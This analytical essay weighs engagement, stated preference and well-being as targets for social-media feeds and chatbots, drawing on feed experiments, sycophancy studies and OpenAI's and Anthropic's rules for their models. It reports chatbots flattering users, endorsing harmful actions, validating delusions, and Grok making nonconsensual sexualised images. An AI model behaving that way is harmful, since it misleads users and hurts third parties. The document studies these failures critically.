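Participants rated tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's list would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, participants preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 55 times in 100. Twitter's own tests had already found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so it increased their use of Twitter while giving them barely more of what they said they wanted overall, and less of what they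 wanted from political tweets.

The algorithm also picked angrier and more hostile political tweets. They expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the recent political tweets, and 46% of them attacked the other side, compared with 38% of the recent ones. After reading the algorithm's tweets, participants felt slightly worse about their political opponents and reported more of every emotion in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back.

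The study has some weaknesses. It captured each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They answered a questionnaire about each of twenty tweets, which people don't normally do when reading a feed, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict. The researchers also used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' emotions and politics. Its judgments gave similar results, so participants' own politics are less likely to have distorted their reading of the tweets, but GPT-4 couldn't check whether participants really wanted what they said they wanted.

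### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the tweets they had collected to simulate the obvious remedy, ranking posts by people's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not. Her new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the other side, and less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

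Suppose a woman's feed contains three attacks on her party and three on the other party. If she rejects only the attacks on her own party, the feed has half as much hostility, and she agrees with all that remains. She may feel better, but the people she argues with are no better off. Some of these attacks are presumably fair criticism, and a person can enjoy criticism of a party without wishing its supporters harm. Even so, asking people removed only the hostility they disliked.

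This may not happen everywhere. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement-based ranking had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. They also mention earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's groups by race or religion instead of party. In that work, ranking by stated preference *reduced* the share of posts from people's own group. Perhaps people favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex, but their own party on reflection as well.

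A small change to the simulated feed worked better. Suppose a participant wants seven of her twenty tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. In a ten-tweet feed, the seven she wants come first, and any of the eight could fill the last three places. Milli and colleagues filled such places with tweets that didn't attack anybody, instead of choosing at random. Hostility fell a great deal, and the feed no longer showed people more of their own side.

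This is a substantive judgment about content, but it overrides nobody because it applies only where the user has no preference. It probably works so well partly because the survey was crude. Rating twenty tweets with only three possible answers produces many ties, and a platform that measured preferences more finely would find fewer.

### Replies that go against people's values

Researchers can also ask people what they care about in general, rather than asking about each post. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A browser extension collected posts from their Following feed, which shows accounts they chose,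 and from their For You feed, which X's algorithm selects. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values.

Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, while the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* attributes the conflict to ranking by engagement, since people respond to posts that provoke them as well as to posts they like.

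Replies seem to do most of the damage. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were where people's behaviour departed from their values. The weights X published in 2023 show how such a rare action could matter so much. Suppose a user interacts with 1,000 posts, replying to 68 and liking the other 932. At 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, the replies contribute 918 points and the likes 466, so two thirds of the total comes from the posts she replied to. (X applies its weights to predicted reactions and may have changed them by 2024, so this is only a rough illustration.)

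Epstein and colleagues observed people without assigning them to different feeds, so they can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Also, a conflict between a post and a person's values doesn't prove that the person would rather not have seen it. A woman who values tolerance may reply to a bigoted post because she values tolerance, and she might be glad of the chance to answer it or wish she had never seen it. A questionnaire about her values can't distinguish these reactions, but a question about the post itself could, like the one Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet.

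The algorithm has changed since then. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in a post on X that it had once favoured replies, but said it no longer did. In August 2026 he wrote that in July X had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. If it is roughly right, X reduced a mismatch between posts and users' values by distinguishing chats with friends from arguments with strangers, without asking users about their values.

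*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that scores posts on Schwartz's values and lets users set the weight of each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from ones ranked by engagement. The experiments show that people can use such controls, but not that they are better off afterwards. Epstein, a coauthor, worries about "value echo chambers", in which people encounter only their own values.

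### A feed that demoted extreme posts

The simulated feeds couldn't show how people would react after living with a new ranking for weeks. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports a trial that could. William Brady and his colleagues recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they gave each participant one of three feeds at random:

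- **Engagement:** posts that users would probably react to came first, roughly as on X or Facebook.
- **Newest first:** this was the comparison group.
- **"Diversified extremity":** the feed demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive conversation more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Participants with this feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, although the researchers had expected them to overestimate this.

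The third feed showed participants less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did, and gave them a more accurate idea of what other people found acceptable. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than participants with the engagement feed did. The researchers had decided in advance that some content deserved less prominence. The greater enjoyment participants reported is hard to reconcile with the view that toxic posts are what people want.

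The third feed made several changes at once, so the trial doesn't show which of them produced the feed's effects. The gain in enjoyment appeared only after the election, on a network whose users lean left. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, at least within two months. Before adopting the design, a company that sells advertising would want to know how it affects time spent as well as enjoyment.

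The feed's designers also faced an easier judgment than some others in this debate. Rude posts spoil a conversation for other people, so a designer can demote them without deciding which subjects are worth reading about. The same ranking would not demote the retired man's films about street lighting unless the comments on them turned rude.

Some feeds change what people believe as well as what they see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier research found no political effects from switching off the algorithm on Meta's platforms, so the result may not hold for every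 feed. A user whose opinions have moved toward those in her feed will probably rate its posts more highly, as Bob did after his conversion to conspiracy theories. Her later approval is therefore weaker evidence of whether the feed suited her in the first place.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A feed can only rank what other people have written. A chatbot writes its own answer, so it can agree with anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They defined an endorsement rate as

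$$\frac{\text{replies that explicitly endorse the action}}{\text{replies that explicitly endorse it} + \text{replies that explicitly don't}}$$

Cheng and colleagues first compared models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with replies people had already given on the forum site Reddit or in advice columns. The human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' average rate as 48% higher. They seem to mean percentage points, since they label each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87%.

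The researchers then tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one example from the study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

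The last set contained 6,560 statements about actions that might be harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed these actions 47% of the time.

The human endorsement rate for the Reddit disputes is 0% only because Cheng and colleagues picked posts where the forum had blamed the author. The models had to answer with a bare verdict, so random answers would have sided with the author half the time. The 51% is therefore a poor score, but not evidence of a strong pull towards flattery in that test. The rate for advice requests leaves out every reply that took no explicit position. A typical model took one in 885 of 3,027 replies, so the 87% describes fewer than a third of its answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, reports that other ways of counting the replies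 led to the same pattern. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so newer chatbots may behave differently.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such answers, with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom readers had blamed in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Each then read a single reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

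Participants then rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares people who received the agreeable answers with people who received the critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
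| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Their judgments did not change with the reply's tone (warm or neutral) or with whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

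Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. (The preprint, which covered 1,604 participants and didn't include the experiment on the reply's supposed author, gave 9% for quality.) Training a chatbot on such ratings would teach it to agree with people.

The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but they don't show how much of the influence comes from flattery, because they had no neutral group. In the live conversations, people's belief that they were right differed by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale between those who were flattered and those who were criticized. Flattery could have raised that belief, criticism could have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried to write neutral replies, but readers often took them as quiet approval.

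It is also unclear who was right in the real disputes. Participants recalled ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and gave only their own side. Some of them had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable may have persuaded them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The case for harm is stronger in the imagined disputes, where many uninvolved readers had blamed the person. Even there, participants reported what they would do, and nobody checked whether a real friendship suffered.

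These findings are directly relevant to the employee who wants revenge. He would describe the stolen credit from his own side, and his colleague wouldn't be there to respond. In the experiments, agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view significantly less often than critical ones. If the employee gives an agreeable reply the highest rating, that rating reflects how the reply felt to him but not how it affects his colleague.

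His rating might also rest on a mistake. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who wanted an impartial opinion and unknowingly got a flattering one has an uninformed preference, much like the founder's wish for praise. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like such answers less if they could see the flattery. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less without weakening its effect. Telling them that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anybody might do more to weaken it.

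### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after they read the replies. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with their participants two to three weeks later in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, and about 95% of those who finished the first session returned for the second.

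Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the ninth group talked about hobbies. Those eight groups differed in whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had personal details about the participant.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and nothing else the researchers varied reliably changed it. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

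The advice was mostly sound, as far as the researchers could tell. An automatic filter replaced harmful messages before anyone saw them. When the researchers later read the messages it had caught, those that looked potentially harmful made up only 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote. Yet people who received personal advice were no better off at the follow-up than people who had chatted about hobbies. Straight after the conversation they felt slightly worse, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. Participants whose chatbot had personal details about them reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't, so advice may do more good when it fits the person.

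The trial doesn't show that chatbots are useless as advisers. The hobby group also talked to a friendly chatbot for 20 minutes, so we can't tell from the results whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. One conversation is a small intervention, and three weeks is a short time to change a career. Participants also reported their own compliance, and some may have exaggerated it.

Well-being questionnaires may miss some of what good advice achieves. If a man takes a chatbot's advice and starts visiting his difficult father every week, he may feel no happier and still be glad he went. A desire theorist could count the visits as a benefit to him, while a hedonist would probably say he had done a good thing that left him somewhat worse off.

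### What each study compared

The studies measured different things, and only some of them recorded anything after the first reaction.

| Study | What people did | What they said they wanted or liked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Addiction* | Spent time on social media and similar apps | Many wanted to spend less, and set limits | Use fell by about 16% with limits |
| Milli and colleagues | Spent longer with Twitter's ranking, in the company's own tests | Slightly preferred its tweets overall, but not its political ones | Felt worse about political opponents straight after reading |
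| Epstein and colleagues | Replied to posts that conflicted with their values | Held values closer to the accounts they followed | Not measured |
| Northwestern University | Posted, liked and shared about as much with every feed | Enjoyed the less toxic feed more after the election | Judged other people's norms more accurately with that feed |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not measured | Rated agreeable answers higher | Were less willing to repair the conflict |
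| Luettgau and colleagues | Mostly followed the advice | Said straight afterwards whether they meant to follow it | No lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies |

Three separate problems appear in these results, and people who criticise "giving users what they want" often run them together.

People sometimes choose what they say they don't want. Smartphone users who set themselves limits did this, as did Twitter users whose feed ranking showed them political tweets they didn't care for. Because the complaint is the users' own, a platform can remedy it by asking them what they want, for instance whether they want more posts like the last one.

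People may also like what harms others. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had already said they liked the agreeable replies, so asking them again would only confirm it. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed had the same problem when it kept the attacks that participants enjoyed. A designer could ask the person on the other side of the quarrel, but the system would then go beyond serving its user's preferences and weigh them against someone else's.

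People may still value what does not help them. Luettgau and colleagues' participants valued the advice enough to act on it. They could tell whether they felt better than before, but not whether they felt better than they would have after a chat about gardening. Only the comparison between groups showed that. A company could tell people about the result and let them decide whether to keep asking for advice. Some would, perhaps for good reasons that a well-being score doesn't measure.

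One person can have all three problems at once. Suppose the employee spends an evening complaining to a chatbot when he had meant to go to bed early. The chatbot agrees with everything he says, and he decides not to speak to his colleague again. He wakes up feeling no better. A bedtime reminder would prevent the late night, but it would not help the colleague and might not improve the employee's mood.

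### Why better data would not choose the measure

Suppose researchers could run a perfect experiment. They assign a million people to two feeds for a year, nobody drops out and everybody answers honestly. The results are as follows:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 60 | 45 |
| Posts that users say they want | 50% | 70% |
| Life satisfaction after a year, out of 10 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

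Feed A scores higher on engagement and life satisfaction, and Feed B scores higher on stated preference. Recruiting another million people would make these results more precise, but it wouldn't establish which feed is better. Choosing between them requires a value judgment about which measure should count most.

The researchers could ask users which row matters, but following their answer would already give authority to stated preference. They could offer both feeds and watch which one people return to, but that would give authority to behaviour. Or they could choose the feed that leaves people better off. They would then need an account of what being better off means, and a life-satisfaction score is one contested measure of it. The length of the experiment also involves a choice. People may like a feed for a week and find it annoying after a month, and an experiment can't determine which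 reaction should take priority.

Results are harder to interpret when a feed changes its users' opinions, as X's did in Gauthier and colleagues' trial. An experiment would measure the users' later approval accurately, but whether that approval should count depends on which of Carroll and colleagues' rules one accepts.

Experiments can still make the choice unnecessary in some cases. Ranking political tweets by engagement on Twitter gave people more hostility and less of what they said they wanted, so a designer who cares about either has a reason to change the ranking. Brady's less toxic feed did well on both enjoyment and accuracy, so a designer can prefer it to the engagement feed without deciding which matters more. And if users in an experiment say they don't want angry political posts, a platform can't defend those posts by saying that its users want them.

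Agreeable chatbots are a harder case because the measures conflict. The user is more satisfied, but somebody else may never get an apology. A larger trial could estimate how many apologies are lost for every thousand satisfied users. It couldn't determine how much satisfaction would make up for a lost apology, or whether users' satisfaction at being told they were right should count when they were wrong.

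## Deployed chatbots and the rules written for them

Cheng and colleagues measured how much agreeable answers appealed to volunteers. In April 2025 OpenAI released a more agreeable chatbot on a service that 500 million people used each week, and withdrew it within days. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and again in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

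### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 25 April. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Citing Bloomberg, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated being hungry, which it wrote.

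OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, some based on whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others on whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

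A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Let $P$ be a reply's score on the primary signal, $T$ its score on the thumbs signal, and $w$ the weight on thumbs:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,T$$

Suppose a candid reply to the founder scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.54 to 0.48. If the weight on thumbs rises to 0.3 and the other falls to 0.7, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.52 to 0.51. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the candid reply's lead on the primary signal hasn't changed.

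The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. In April OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In May it added that the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. So the thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only that signal.

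Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, asked experts to try the model, and given it to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's written rules already discouraged it. The users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

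Users' approval therefore served both as a training signal and as evidence that the training had worked. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will show an improvement. The experts were useful because they judged the replies by a different standard.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

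OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback, and so rejected the idea that a rating is itself a preference the company should serve. This stops short of judging what people ought to want. OpenAI objected that the replies were "disingenuous", which is a procedural objection, like the one to the founder's wish for praise. The affirmations about hunger are different, because a person with an eating disorder might know what she was getting and want it anyway.

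### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that GPT-5 was cold, and some wrote about losing GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Anderson and colleagues note that users had first complained that the assistant was too affirming and then that it wasn't warm enough.

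People missed the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April version, which had lasted only a few days. The ordinary version was agreeable too, and it was among the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Its admirers may have valued it partly for the agreeableness that critics called a fault.

These protests are better evidence of what people wanted than a thumbs-up is. Someone who presses a button after one reply is judging only that reply, whereas many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months and had tried its replacement. They also kept asking for it back after reading the criticism of sycophancy, so at least some had an informed preference for the old model. But people who were glad to see it go had no reason to write to OpenAI, and nobody knows how many there were.

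OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said then that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which is several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million. The figure understates the model's appeal, because by then people had to pay for access and pick it from a menu.

It is harder to establish what those people valued. According to OpenAI, some of them had praised its warmth and its help with creative ideas. Neither requires a chatbot to take the user's side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone did not affect people's judgments of a quarrel, but the chatbot's endorsement did. A company could keep the warmth, drop most of the flattery, and learn more about what users valued from any complaints that remained.

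Some people presumably would. A lonely man might know that the chatbot agrees with everyone and still like being agreed with. A desire theorist has little reason to discount this, especially if using the chatbot doesn't interfere with anything else the man wants. An objective list theorist would say he is missing real friendship, but taking away the chatbot wouldn't necessarily give him that. His wish also came partly from using the product, like Bob's taste for conspiracy theories, so it is weak evidence that he was right to start using it.

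### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how often flattery changed what anyone believed or did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort her beliefs, judgments or actions. That potential can exist without being abused, as it does between most doctors and their patients.

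The researchers used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Software grouped similar cases and wrote summaries, so nobody had to read a private conversation.

In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told people they were right to think that they were being stalked by intelligence agencies or that they were prophets. In cases of value-judgment distortion, it called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. In cases of action distortion, it wrote out full romantic messages for people and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

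The table gives the rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column comes from a separate collection of conversations that users rated.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Ratings where such signs appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average |
| Of value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found that week | Below average |
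| Of actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Below average |

(Signs of distorted action can be more common than severe potential because the researchers looked for them in moderate cases too.)

Although these rates are low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

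The model that did the rating was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

#### How people rated these conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of distortion and every subject the researchers checked. Users mostly asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted Claude's answers without being pushed.

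The pattern reversed in conversations where people seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its values and then regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Anthropic takes this as evidence that people experience such conversations differently afterwards than they see them at the time.

The ratings don't establish this, though it may be right. The researchers recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, so the poor ratings for these conversations are unsurprising. They also compared different conversations rather than tracking whether the same person approved at first and regretted it later. A man who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would probably not have come back to complain, so the method wouldn't count his action as distorted.

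People who had adopted false beliefs are a more troubling group, because they went on rating their conversations highly. Some had ended relationships or lost money. Most of them would never express regret to the company, so Anderson and colleagues' plan to train chatbots on reduced regret would miss them. Their preference for such a chatbot still fails a procedural test because it rests on a mistake, but someone else has to notice the mistake.

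Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. A reward model then chose among them. If it favored disempowering answers, they should have become more common as it chose from a larger number, and if it penalized them, they should have become rarer. The rate hardly changed. So the reward model didn't favor these answers as the users who pressed thumbs-up did, but it didn't penalize them much either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

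In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or only the kind of users who rate conversations changed.

#### What counts as taking over someone's judgment

Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, and that a chatbot which substitutes its judgment for theirs may disempower them, even when this is meant to help. This is close to pure procedural assessment, with one exception. In the study's first step, the researchers discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because a chatbot shouldn't empower people to do harm.

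If the employee only asked who was in the right, his conversation could have stayed in the study, along with the workplace quarrels in which Claude described people's tactics as a "kill shot". If he said that he wanted to ruin his colleague, it would probably have been discarded. The study is therefore likely to understate the harm that chatbots help users do to others.

Some good answers may also count against Claude under the researchers' scheme. Suppose the employee asks several times whether revenge would be wrong. Claude does best if it helps him clarify his own values and offers more than one perspective. If it keeps giving him verdicts, it becomes an "arbiter", whether the verdict is "yes, it would be wrong" or "no, he deserves it". But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a critical verdict left people much more willing to apologise than an agreeable one, so the answer that is best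 for the colleague may count as a small loss of empowerment for the employee.

I don't think this can be fixed by better measurement, since the two studies are protecting different people.

 The choice between them depends on how much the colleague's interests should count in a conversation he isn't part of.

The study also does not show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who could have been just as quick to call him toxic. Finding out would require a comparison group. Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. Anthropic has since let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's use.

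### Grok and the women in the photographs

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok edited the photographs and posted the results publicly, where the women could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of invented people, so it isn't a count of victims.

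X first limited the image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. This limit didn't distinguish between requests, so a man who wanted to humiliate a woman could still do it if he subscribed. Several days later, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then found that it sometimes still did, even after they told it that the person in the picture didn't consent.

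Some of these users wanted the women to suffer, and Harsanyi's exclusion covers them because they took pleasure in someone else's harm. Others probably gave the women no thought and just wanted the pictures. Their wish isn't hostile in Harsanyi's sense, since they would have enjoyed the pictures as much if the women had never found out. A system that excluded only malice and envy would still count their pleasure, and with enough such users the total could again outweigh the harm to one woman.

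The better reason to refuse is that the woman pictured hasn't agreed. Grok wouldn't have needed to work out the user's motives to apply that reason. It would still have needed to consider what the request was for, because the technical task is the same when a woman asks to see herself in a swimsuit she is thinking of buying. A company could be entirely neutral about people's tastes and still need to make this distinction.

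### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions form a hierarchy in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model within what both allow.

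Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies less on rules and more on a description of the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi thinks the October edition of the Model Spec has widened the contrast between the two documents, partly because OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity when it cut most of its guidance on style.

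The two documents nevertheless recommend similar behaviour on most of the questions that matter here:

| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Keep to firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences | Weigh likelihood, severity and consent, with a few absolute bans |
| Risks the user takes alone | Point out what she may have overlooked, then let her decide | Weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and usually favour autonomy |
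| Reliance | Strengthen her ability to understand, choose and act for herself | Accept reliance that she would endorse on reflection |
| Engagement | Don't optimise for immediate approval | Be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is |
| Moralising | Help her reflect without replacing her judgment | Don't lecture people who haven't asked |

#### Harm to other people

Neither company is neutral about requests that would hurt someone else. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains "red-line" principles against using its models for severe harms such as acts of violence, and thezvi reports that these haven't changed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the core value of care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected.

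Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the new examples, involving a much smaller harm, in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The objection is to the means, since there is nothing wrong with wanting a refund.

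Anthropic wants Claude to consider what users say they are trying to do. Claude should explain how to reset a bank account password, but not to someone who says he wants to rob his grandmother, even though the information is the same. This rule applies only to people who state their intentions, but it means that a request's purpose can be a reason to refuse it. Claude would presumably tell an employee how to compile a record of errors at work, but it would have a reason not to if he added that he wanted to destroy a colleague.

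Neither document clearly settles the harder version, in which his plan is lawful, his complaint is partly justified and he says nothing about revenge. Thezvi criticizes the new examples in the Spec in general for having answers too obvious to show what the model should do in difficult cases, and that criticism applies here.

#### Risks to the user

OpenAI warns, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that a model which "privately decides" what a user really wants in their own affairs would undermine that user's agency. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or more time for thought. The model can mention that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

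This is procedural assessment followed by deference. It suits the founder's case very well, since ChatGPT should tell her about the losses and then help with whatever she decides. It suits the employee's case less well, because the email example is about the sender's regret, and that argument no longer applies if he is certain he won't regret it. Any remaining objection has to be based on the harm to the recipient.

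Another example resembles the case of the viewer at 1 a.m. A user has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic, ChatGPT should ask whether she means to make an exception and order it if she says yes. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because that isn't the sort of order she was worried about.

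So her earlier request gets her only one question. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least enough to make changing their minds a nuisance. He and OpenAI disagree about which of her choices should have authority. OpenAI favours the latest one, perhaps because a product that refuses an adult's clear order is likely to cause trouble. But she presumably made the rule because she knew what she would later choose. A stricter restriction would be no more paternalistic if she set it herself.

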